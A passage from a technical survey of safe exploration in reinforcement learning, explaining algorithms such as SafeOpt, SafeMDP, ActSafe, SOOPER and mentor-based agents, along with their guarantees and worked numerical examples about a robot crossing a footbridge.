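3. Within the safe set, it marks the options that could be the best, along with the expanders, meaning options where a favourable reading would certify something new.
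4. It tests the marked option with the widest interval.

The expanders distinguish SafeOpt from ordinary optimisation under uncertainty. An algorithm that only looked for high values among safe options could settle on the best of them and never test a lower-value option at the edge of the set that would show better ones to be safe.

The guarantee assumes that f has a known Lipschitz constant L, that a number B bounds its roughness relative to the kernel, and that the measurement noise is bounded and averages zero. The seed set must contain at least one option, and all its options must be safe. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, two things hold together. Every option that SafeOpt ever tests is safe, and from round t* onward, the option with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best reachable one. Here t* is the smallest whole number that satisfies

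t* / (β·γ) ≥ C·(|R₀| + 1) / ε².

R₀ is the set of options that the agent could eventually certify with perfect measurements, and C depends on the noise. γ is the most information that t* measurements can provide about f, and the intervals extend √β standard deviations on each side of the mean. An option is reachable if an agent that knows f only to within ε could certify it by repeating the Lipschitz step from the seed set. The theorem gives no guarantee about a better option on the far side of a gap.

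The safety half holds only if the intervals are right at every option in every round. Sui and colleagues use β = 2B + 300γ·ln³(t/δ) in round t. Even if γ is only 1, an agent in its tenth round with δ = 5% would need intervals of about 211 standard deviations on each side. With intervals that wide, the robot would hardly ever certify a new speed, so practical versions use much narrower intervals and give up the theorem's guarantee. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants also calculate the safe set from the Gaussian process alone, without the Lipschitz constant.

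Sui and colleagues tested the algorithm on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a badly chosen pattern could hurt the patient. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used it to tune the controller of a flying robot, starting from a single safe setting. Since SafeOpt treats low reward and danger as the same thing, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended it to several separate safety limits. The robot on the bridge needs this extension because it has to move fast while keeping sway low. *GoSafe* (2021) tries to get past gaps by running experiments outside the certified set and stopping them early when they approach danger. It finds the best overall setting if that setting can be reached safely in this way.

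### Being able to return

SafeOpt assumes that the agent can choose any option after each test, but many actions change which options are available next. The robot could roll down a steep bank unharmed and then be unable to climb back up, even though every state on the way is safe in itself.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. An exploration policy is safe at level p if some return policy gets the agent home with probability at least p after it is recalled at a random time. This probability accounts for both chance in the environment and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics.

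Small examples show why simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe states and actions isn't enough, because the same action can be harmless once but ruinous if repeated. Knowing that some way home exists isn't enough either. If one of two paths leads home, the other is a dead end, and the agent can't tell them apart, a way back certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it.

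Planning with the average of the possible models fails too. Suppose a gate on the robot's way home either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, each push has an independent 50% chance of opening the gate, so ten pushes would almost certainly be enough. In reality, there is a 50% chance that the gate will stay shut however often the robot pushes.

Deciding whether any policy meets this definition is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They plan in the average model but subtract a penalty wherever the transition probabilities are uncertain, and they prove that the resulting estimate never overstates the chance of getting home. The agent first computes the best policy for getting home under this penalty, then the most informative exploration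 policy that keeps the chance of getting home high enough. Some safe policies fail the stricter condition, so the agent explores less than it safely could.

### Mapping a crater without falling in

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined returnability with SafeOpt. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows exactly where each action leads, and actions have no random effects. It doesn't know which states are safe, so it models safety with a Gaussian process. A state enters the set it may visit only if it meets three conditions:

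- The Lipschitz rule certifies it from a state already in the set.
- The agent can reach it in one step from that set.
- The agent can get back to that set through certified states.

The algorithm then travels by the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest interval and takes a measurement there.

The guarantee resembles SafeOpt's, but it also requires that the agent can travel between any two starting states without leaving the starting set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state along the agent's path is safe. Also with probability at least 1 − δ, at some point within the first t* measurements, the set of states it may visit will include every state it could safely reach with measurements accurate to ε, and none that it couldn't safely reach with perfect measurements. The formula for t* is the same as SafeOpt's, except that |R₀| replaces |R₀| + 1.

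Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on a real height map of Mars, 120 metres by 70. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but their algorithm, SafeMDP, used a stricter limit of 25°. One corner had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements and stayed out of the crater. A version that ignored whether the rover could return soon got stuck. A version that ignored the slopes drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move, as did random exploration. A version without expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of measurements.

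For these runs, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which gives intervals of 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the Gaussian process is an accurate model, the true value at a given point falls below its interval about 8% of the time. They chose this β to aim for safety at each step, not jointly over the whole run. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover these runs, but the result is evidence that the method works on one map with tuned settings.

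### How the safe set and the model limit each other

An agent that doesn't know where its actions lead needs a model of the dynamics to compute a way back, but it has to act to improve that model. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study this dependence in its simplest form. Their model assigns to each state and action a set of possible next states that must include the true one. A "feasible zone" is a set of state-action pairs in which every state is safe and every next state possible under the model is also in the zone. An agent inside such a zone therefore always has another safe action available.

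Their algorithm repeatedly computes the largest feasible zone under the current model, explores that zone fully, and removes every transition that the data rule out. This leaves only the observed transitions inside the zone. The algorithm also removes transitions outside the zone that would require the dynamics to change faster than the Lipschitz constant allows.

Yang and colleagues also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. The largest zone under a model can grow only if the agent rules out a possible transition outside the zone, but all its data come from inside. Without a rule that connects those data to transitions outside, the zone never changes.

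The model never becomes less accurate and the zone never shrinks. With finitely many states and actions, the process stops after finitely many rounds, when exploring the zone can no longer improve the model and the model can no longer justify a larger zone. The final zone can still leave out actions that are safe. Suppose the robot's motor has only whole-number speeds, and the robot knows that its margin at 5 km/h is exactly 0.45. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, this certifies speeds up to 5.9 km/h, so 6 km/h remains forbidden even if the true margin there is 0.2. More crossings at 5 km/h can't change that, but a better engineering analysis that lowered the constant to 0.4 would extend the certified range to 6.1 km/h.

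In tests on standard control tasks, the algorithm reached an equilibrium in a few rounds without breaking a safety limit. Yang and colleagues had to approximate the second step because finding every removable transition is NP-hard. Their method also requires an environment without randomness, in which the agent can start from any state.

### ActSafe: certifying whole policies

When a robot has continuous movements and noisy dynamics, the agent can't list every state, so it needs a different kind of safe set. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) certifies policies rather than states. A policy is safe if its expected total harm over an episode is at most d. The agent knows how much harm each action does in each state, but not how its actions change the state.

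A Gaussian process fitted to past transitions gives a range of plausible dynamics. For each policy, the agent calculates the expected harm under the worst of these dynamics. If that harm is below d, policies that choose nearly the same actions are also safe, because Lipschitz constants bound how much a small change in action can increase the harm. The footbridge example used the same rule, with speeds instead of policies.

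The agent learns in two phases. In the first, it ignores reward and runs whichever safe policy should take it through the states and actions where its model is most uncertain. The data narrow the range of plausible dynamics, which lowers the worst-case harm of many policies, so more of them qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward among the safe policies.

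The theorem assumes normally distributed noise, Lipschitz dynamics and harm, continuous policies, dynamics whose roughness relative to the kernel has a known bound, and at least one policy known to be safe at the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected harm is then at most d in every episode. With the same probability, the agent can find a policy within ε of the best one reachable in H expansions of the safe set, once the number of episodes n satisfies

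n / (γ·β⁴) ≥ K·(H + 1)·T⁶ / ε²,

where T is the number of steps in an episode and K collects constants such as the noise level and the largest possible harm. Because of the sixth power, doubling the length of an episode multiplies the right-hand side by 64.

In simulations with Gaussian processes, the agent learned to swing up a pendulum, alone and on a moving cart, from ten episodes of exploration without ever breaking the safety limits. A version that planned with the average model broke them, which supports planning for the worst case, though the cautious agent ended with a lower reward.

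For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data, and used the disagreement between the networks to measure uncertainty. This version did far less harm during learning than the methods they compared it with, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. It also first collected 200,000 steps of data in a warm-up period when harm wasn't counted. A network with random initial weights can't predict which actions are dangerous, so anyone using this version on a real robot would have to supervise the warm-up.

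### Falling back on a cautious policy

The agent may earn almost no reward during ActSafe's first phase. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate phase by giving the agent a safe default, a cautious policy called a policy prior. This policy may come from a simulator or from recorded data, and it can be slow or clumsy.

During an episode, their algorithm, SOOPER, tracks the harm done so far. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic forecast of the harm still to come if the agent takes that action and then follows the prior. If the total is below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior takes over. With a limit of 10, for instance, an agent that has done 4 units of harm and forecasts 5 more may continue, but one that has done 6 and forecasts 5 must hand over to the prior. SOOPER raises the forecast wherever the model is uncertain,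 so the agent hands over early in unfamiliar places and later as it learns.

Between episodes, the agent practises in its learned model, where it can freely take dangerous actions. A practice episode ends as soon as the rule would hand control to the prior, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid handing over control when it can safely do better by itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting states and actions where the model is uncertain, which replaces ActSafe's first phase.

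Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected harm stays within the limit in every episode. Their assumptions about the noise and the dynamics are similar to ActSafe's, but they make a stronger assumption about the prior, which is that following it from any state does no more expected harm than following the best safe policy. This matters because the agent may hand control to the prior in states that the prior would never have entered on its own. For example, a policy that drives slowly along the middle of a road may be unable to recover from a skid.

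They also bound the regret over N episodes by a quantity proportional to √N times a power of the information gain. The regret is therefore sublinear if the information gain grows slowly enough. ActSafe's theorem covers only the policy chosen at the end and doesn't limit the reward lost before then.

In five simulated tasks where the prior came from a model with the wrong dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training and matched or beat every other method that did so. Wendl and colleagues also trained it directly on a small remote-controlled racing car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER stayed within the limit and ended with roughly twice the reward of the prior, which came from a physics simulator.

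### Planning against sampled models

ActSafe has to find the worst of infinitely many plausible models, which no computer can do exactly, so its practical version uses an approximation that the theorem doesn't cover. Vignola and colleagues replace this search with a finite check. Before learning starts, their algorithm draws M complete models of the dynamics at random from the Gaussian process. In every episode, the agent's policy must satisfy

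expected harm under model m ≤ d − Δ, for every m from 1 to M.

If M is large enough, at least one of the samples is probably close to the true dynamics. The agent doesn't have to identify that sample, because its policy is safe under all of them. The tightening Δ covers the remaining difference between that sample and the true dynamics. As data arrive, the algorithm pulls each sample back inside the current confidence bounds. If those bounds are correct, this can only bring a sample closer to the true dynamics. The samples become more alike, and policies that looked dangerous under an outlying sample become available.

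If a single sample has probability q of lying within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, then M must be at least ln(δ)/ln(1 − q). The proof shows only that q is at least exp(−m(B²/2 + φ(ζ))), where m is the number of state variables, B bounds the roughness of the prior model's error, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. With two state variables and δ = 5%, this bound gives more than 160 samples if B is 2 and about 24,000 if B is 3, even ignoring φ(ζ).

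The other half of the calculation is also demanding. The tightening is

Δ = ζ·√m·T²·C/σ,

where C is the largest harm possible in one step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For an episode of 100 steps with C = 1, σ = 0.1 and two state variables, keeping Δ down to 1 requires a sample within 0.000007 of the truth. Samples that close are extremely rare. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large, and in their Gaussian process experiments they used 30.

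### Exploration as a constraint

Many algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward, and someone has to choose its size. If the bonus is too large, the agent studies things that don't matter, and if it is too small, the agent stops learning early. Vignola and colleagues instead require every policy to pass through at least a minimum amount of model uncertainty in expectation. The agent runs the policy with the highest predicted reward if it meets this minimum, and otherwise picks the most rewarding safe policy that does.

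Eventually, no safe policy can meet the requirement. The agent can then conclude that its model is accurate along the paths of all the policies it could safely run, so it stops exploring and returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

The theorems rest on five assumptions:

- The noise is normally distributed.
- The agent has a prior model whose error, measured against the kernel, is at most B.
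- The agent has a safe default that stays below the harm limit, with room to spare, under all the dynamics this prior allows.
- The prior model and the kernel are Lipschitz continuous.
- The information gain grows slowly: its cube must become negligible compared with the number of observations.

The first three give the safety theorem. If M is large enough and Δ is smaller than the room to spare, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected harm is at most d in every episode and for the policy returned at the end.

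All five together give the second theorem. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the algorithm stops by the first episode n for which n ≥ K·γ³/ε², where K depends on the task and γ is the information gain after n episodes. The policy it returns is then within ε of the best policy in a comparison set. This set contains the policies that stay below the harm limit by slightly more than ε + Δ and are connected to an initially safe policy by a continuous path of policies that all do the same. As with the gap in the footbridge's safe speeds, a better policy is excluded if a region of dangerous ones separates it from the initially safe policies.

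### Results in simulation and on a racing car

On the pendulum and cart tasks, the algorithm kept within the harm limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum task, the algorithm also learned faster than ActSafe with either three or five episodes of pure exploration. These results support checking many models more than they support the theorems, because the main experiments drew fresh randomness at every simulated step instead of keeping complete sampled models, a shortcut the proof doesn't cover. In a separate comparison, the algorithm also stayed within the limit when it used complete models drawn once at the start, as in the theory.

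For larger tasks, Vignola and colleagues replaced the samples with an ensemble of five neural networks, and they state that this version doesn't inherit the guarantees. They trained it on simulated benchmarks from five starting points, five times each. It stayed within the limit in every run and earned more reward than the other methods that did so, including SOOPER. The starting points were based on recorded data from a policy that could itself be unsafe.

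They then ran the ensemble version on a racing car like the one in the SOOPER experiment. The car adjusted its controls 60 times a second, and because its sensors and motors had delays, the agent had to plan from 45 numbers describing recent positions and commands. Training began with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy and continued for 75 episodes on the real car. In three repetitions, the car's reward rose above that of the initial policy, and its average harm stayed below the limit. The car did more harm during training when the agent relied on the average of the networks' forecasts instead of satisfying the limit under each forecast.

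### A limit on the average

ActSafe, SOOPER and Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning all guarantee a limit on the expected harm of an episode, so individual episodes can still exceed it. The 1 − δ or 1 − 2δ in the theorems is the probability that expected harm stays within this limit throughout learning, not the probability that no harm occurs.

For the racing car, harm was the energy lost in collisions with the tyres. The limit was an average of 15 per episode, which permitted light contact. A car that drove cleanly in 99 episodes out of 100 and lost 1,000 units of energy in the other would average 10 and count as safe. Controlling the average may be reasonable when the damage is repairable.

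A limit on average harm is a poor fit for a robot that a single fall into the river would destroy. If harm is 1 when the robot falls in and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.001 allows an average of one fall per 1,000 crossings. At that rate the robot will probably not survive 1,000 crossings, even though the agent stays within its limit throughout. Vignola and colleagues suggest limits on individual states, instead of averages, for future work.

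## Abstaining or asking for help when errors cannot be repaired

A limit on average harm can fail even if the average keeps falling. Suppose the robot's chance of falling into the river on delivery t is 1/(t + 1), so it is one half on the first delivery, one third on the second and so on. The average risk per delivery shrinks towards zero, and over the first 999 deliveries it is only 0.65%. But the chance of surviving n deliveries is

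1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

so only one robot in 1,000 survives 999 deliveries. If the risk were 1/(t + 1)² instead, the chance of survival would stay above a half however long the run. What matters is the sum of the risks: 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … stays below 0.65.

Sublinear regret is too weak a standard for survival because it requires only that the average loss per step shrink. An agent that faces irreparable errors has to keep its total risk small over the whole run. Because of the "Heaven or Hell" problem, it can't do this by trial and error alone. Researchers have therefore let the agent ask a mentor, or have given it a safe default and assumed a limit on how much rewards differ between similar cases.

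### Why trying everything ends in ruin

Even asymptotic optimality, a much weaker goal than low regret, leads an agent into traps, which are states from which it can never recover. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study this goal in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. In every environment that a computer could simulate, an asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, so past damage doesn't count against it.

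Suppose that over an endless run, the robot keeps coming to a certain kind of bridge but crosses one only five times. Another possible environment would give the robot the same observations, but a sixth crossing there would bring the highest possible reward forever. The robot would behave the same way in that environment and miss this reward, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every possible environment must therefore keep trying every course of action that remains open to it. If each try has a probability of at least p of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − p)^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

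Under the theorem, any event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach, with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer cause its own destruction, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always could. The proof assumes that no strategy can earn nearly the highest possible reward forever in the true environment. Existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

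The theorem does not apply to a Bayesian agent that maximises its expected reward, because such an agent may stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always earns 0.5, and an untried one may start earning 1 at some unknown time, or never. The agent discounts later rewards by 10% per step. At the start, a single try raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. After a failed try at step 100, the probability that the action will never earn 1 is 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the familiar action, so the agent never tries again. It may miss a large reward, but to avoid that risk it would have to keep testing forever.

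Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act. It asks the mentor to act more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Because its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of asking goes to zero. Its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

Mentee was tested in a simulated grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that, once entered, gave a penalty of 30 at every step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked the mentor for help on about 7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. However, only its exploration is safe, because when it acts on its own beliefs it can still walk into a trap it has wrongly judged harmless.

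### Copying only what a safe mentor might do

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, closes this gap for a small class of environments. The agent has a single run without resets, and the environment has finitely many states. The agent also has a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both the dynamics and the mentor's behaviour. At every step, the agent either acts or delegates, which means that it lets the mentor choose the action and watches. The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

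- It never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- It takes an action that is best in the long run with a probability of more than ε.

The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It removes hypotheses whose probability falls below a small threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action in that situation under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it acts, and otherwise it delegates to the mentor. Because the mentor never enters a trap, an action that passes this check is safe unless the agent has removed the true hypothesis, which has a small chance of happening.

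Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either the bridge is sound and the mentor crosses it 10% of the time, or it is rotten and the mentor never crosses. The robot delegates because the mentor would never cross under the second hypothesis. If the mentor crosses even once, the robot can rule out rot. If the mentor takes the road 44 times in a row, the probability that the bridge is sound falls from 50% to below 1%. This inference depends on the condition about ε, because if a mentor might ignore a good bridge forever, the robot could learn nothing about the bridge from seeing the mentor take the road.

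Kosoy measures the length of the run by H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For a fixed list of hypotheses, regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4) and, with high probability, the number of delegations grows at most in proportion to H^(1/4). Making the run 16 times as long therefore multiplies the bound on regret by about 8 and the bound on delegations by about 2. Both bounds also grow roughly in proportion to N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses.

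This regret is measured against the best possible policy, not against the mentor. If no action leads to a trap, even a mentor that acts at random meets both conditions for a small enough ε, and the agent can still learn to act almost optimally.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more general environments. The agent considers an infinite list of world-models, which can be every environment that a program could simulate within set limits on time and memory. The true environment must be on the list, but it can have infinitely many states, and its behaviour can depend on everything that has happened so far.

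The agent ranks the models by their current probability and selects them in that order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models. Setting β closer to 1 includes less probable models and makes the agent more cautious.

Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. It decides when by drawing one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculating the reward the mentor would get if both were true. It defers if this reward exceeds the worst-case forecast of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if that forecast is zero. In the long run, the agent's expected reward at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

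The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the robot driving onto a rotten bridge. The builder doesn't have to define the event or even think of it. It only has to be simple enough for a program to recognise it within the limits on time and memory. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E before the mentor does:

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior probability of a "twin" world that the proof constructs. The twin behaves exactly like the true world until E happens, and from then on its reward is zero forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can count against the twin relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the twin therefore stays among the models that the agent considers. Under the twin, any plan that begins by causing E is worth zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers.

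The required β can be very close to 1. If the twin has a prior probability of one in a million and the builder accepts a 1% chance of failure, β must be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor takes every action, which raises the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

A cautious agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

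Cohen and Hutter's results on reward hold only in the limit and give no rate of convergence, and nobody can compute the agent's policy except for very simple lists of models. Ebtekar and Cohen have since proved that their own Bayesian agent has sublinear regret relative to the best mentor. They also prove that its reward-maximising policy doesn't trigger a given simple event until a mentor has done so. They leave computable approximations to future work.

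### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues replace Bayesian beliefs with a measure of how similar two situations are. At each step, the agent sees n numbers describing the situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of these chances equals the chance of surviving the whole run, even if the risks at different steps depend on each other.

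The agent never observes these chances. A robot that crosses safely learns that the bridge held, but not whether its chance of holding was 97% or 99.9%. All of the agent's information about safety comes from observing the mentor's actions.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving all T steps minus the agent's chance. Plaut and colleagues want this difference to go to zero as T grows, which they call subconstant regret. A longer run can carry less total risk because the agent knows T in advance and uses stricter settings for longer runs.

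The main assumption is *local generalization*. If the mentor took some action in situation x′, then taking it in situation x, instead of doing what the mentor would do there, raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Suppose the mentor crossed a bridge at −2 °C, today is one degree colder, and L is 0.001 per degree. Copying the mentor's decision then adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

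### Why similarity isn't enough

Even with local generalization and a mentor who is never in danger, an agent can be almost certain to fail. Plaut and colleagues prove this with two possible actions and situations spread evenly between 0 and 1. They divide this range into many equal sections. In each section, one action is safe throughout, while the other is safe at the edges but slightly dangerous in the middle. Which action is safe throughout varies independently from section to section, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking for help in another.

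With L = 1, a million steps and 10,000 sections, an agent that asks 1,000 times never asks in at least 90% of the sections. It has to guess there, so it chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong choice carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is only about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. Plaut and colleagues show that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the number of sections can always grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T, and the agent's worst-case chance of survival then goes to zero.

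The construction requires a mentor whose policy switches between the two actions more often as T grows. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "cross if the load is below some weight" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule crosses with a heavy load and turns back with a lighter one.

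A finite VC dimension is enough for their theorem if the situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. For arbitrary situations, they require a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many errors an opponent can force on a learner by choosing each situation in turn. The rules about weight don't meet this stricter requirement, because the opponent can always choose a load between the heaviest one known to be allowed and the lightest one known to be forbidden.

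### How the algorithm limits both the number and the size of errors

The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. It keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following. At random steps it asks the mentor, and it lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently.
2. At other steps it picks a policy at random according to these weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
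3. It searches for an earlier situation, close to the present one, in which it asked and the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks.

Learning the weights limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the check limits the risk each departure adds. For n = 1, L = 1 and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks at random on 10% of steps and departs from the mentor's choice about 100 times. Each departure adds at most 0.01% to the risk, so the total added risk is at most about 1%.

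In general, the total regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks therefore go to zero. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be almost as reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use an agent in a high-stakes application that lacks a mentor who is almost always safe.

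As with any argument from similar cases, cases treated as close together must be similarly dangerous. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, describing the spots by size alone would violate local generalization.

### From survival to reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the method to earning reward in environments with traps and infinitely many states. Regret is the difference between the expected total rewards of the mentor and the agent when each runs separately for T steps from the same starting state.

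Plaut and colleagues prove the result through three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. A learner that sees the correct action at every step becomes one that sees it only when it asks.
2. Adding the check for unfamiliar situations turns this learner into an agent that avoids catastrophe.
3. Any agent that avoids catastrophe under all the allowed survival chances also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

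The third reduction doesn't change the algorithm. Because the agent never observes the survival chances, it behaves the same way whatever they are, and its guarantee holds for all their possible values. The proof can therefore use values taken from the environment's transition probabilities. The guarantee then limits how far the agent's states can drift from those the mentor would reach.

The proof splits regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. Entering a bad state can lose the reward of every remaining step, so its probability is multiplied by up to T. The regret in reward is therefore at most T + 1 times the total regret for catastrophe. The total regret for catastrophe goes to zero as T grows, so the average regret in reward per step does too.

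The final bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table gives the rates for a run of a million steps, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms left out. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophe: added risk over the whole run | 1% | 52% |
| Avoiding catastrophe: share of steps with a question | 10% | 72% |
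| Earning reward: average loss per step | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Earning reward: share of steps with a question | 3% | 53% |

When ten numbers describe each situation, the agent has so many kinds of situation to cover that it still asks for help on most steps after a million steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce how often it asks.

Their agent also learns only to match its mentor. If the mentor always takes the road, the theorem guarantees the robot only an average of nearly 0.6 per delivery, even if the bridge is sound. Kosoy's agent would eventually use the bridge, but that guarantee requires a mentor who sometimes crosses it and a finite list of hypotheses.

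### Abstaining without a mentor

When no mentor is available, an agent can still abstain. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent has a policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step it either follows that policy (commits) or abstains for a reward of zero. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that committing is worthwhile in one fully familiar situation, and that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. The farther a situation is from the familiar one, the worse an error could be.

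Two impossibility theorems show what caution has to achieve and where it stops helping. In the first, extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite. If the reward for committing at distance d is 1 − L·d, an agent that always commits at the first step has an expected loss of at least L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite. Standard algorithms for such problems fail in this way because they begin by trying every action at least once. Waiting a fixed number of steps before the first blind commitment doesn't help either.

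In the second theorem, every situation in a run of T steps lies at distance T from the familiar one. Committing always earns 1 in a good world and 1 − L·T in a bad one. An agent that never commits loses T in the good world, and an agent that commits even once loses at least L·T − 1 in the bad one. Abstaining reveals nothing, so the agent can't tell the worlds apart before it first commits. If the two worlds are equally likely, any agent's expected regret is at least the smaller of T/2 and (L·T − 1)/2, which grows in proportion to T.

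Between these extremes, the agent can learn. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar situation and divides it into small cubes. It then applies three rules:

- If the situation is outside the trusted region, abstain.
- If the evidence from this cube already shows that committing is harmful, abstain.
- Otherwise, commit and record the reward.

The evidence shows harm when the average recorded reward, plus a confidence margin and an allowance for variation within the cube, is below zero. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

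(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The last term covers good opportunities outside the trusted region that the agent passes up. It is negligible if distances follow a normal distribution, but it shrinks slowly relative to T if extreme situations are common. Under a standard Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, 4.6% of situations fall outside the region in a run of a million steps, and 2.3% still do in a run of a trillion.

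The exponent (n + 1)/(n + 2) determines how fast the average loss inside the region falls. For n = 1, the exponent is 2/3. Ignoring the logarithms, the average loss after a million steps is about 0.01, and halving it requires a run 8 times as long. For n = 10, the exponent is 11/12, the average loss after a million steps is about 0.32, and halving it requires a run 4,096 times as long.

The logarithms weaken the bound further. With L + σ² and the hidden constant both set to 1, the first term alone exceeds T until the run reaches about 25 million steps for n = 1, and about 10^390 steps for n = 10. An agent that always abstains never has a regret above T, so for shorter runs the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement over always abstaining.

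Liaw and Plaut also ran simulations with n = 1 and up to 500,000 steps. Their algorithm performed well in all four settings. A standard algorithm without caution performed well in three but failed badly in the fourth, where distances followed a Cauchy distribution and committing became more harmful as distance increased.

### Acting until the evidence shows harm

Inside the trusted region, Liaw and Plaut's agent commits in every cube it hasn't tried before and stops only once the evidence shows harm, because it can't learn about the reward for committing in any other way. By contrast, the robot at the footbridge taps until it has enough evidence that the bridge is sound, and SafeOpt tests an option only after certifying it as safe.

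In a run of a million steps with n = 1, L = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the agent usually stops committing in a cube after five or six commitments if committing there loses 5 on average. If the average loss is 1, it may take hundreds. The region contains more than 2,700 cubes, and the agent learns about each one separately.

Safety therefore comes from limiting how large an error can be. The radius of the region is ln T, or 13.8 for a million steps, so a single commitment there loses at most about 14, which the agent can make up over a million steps.

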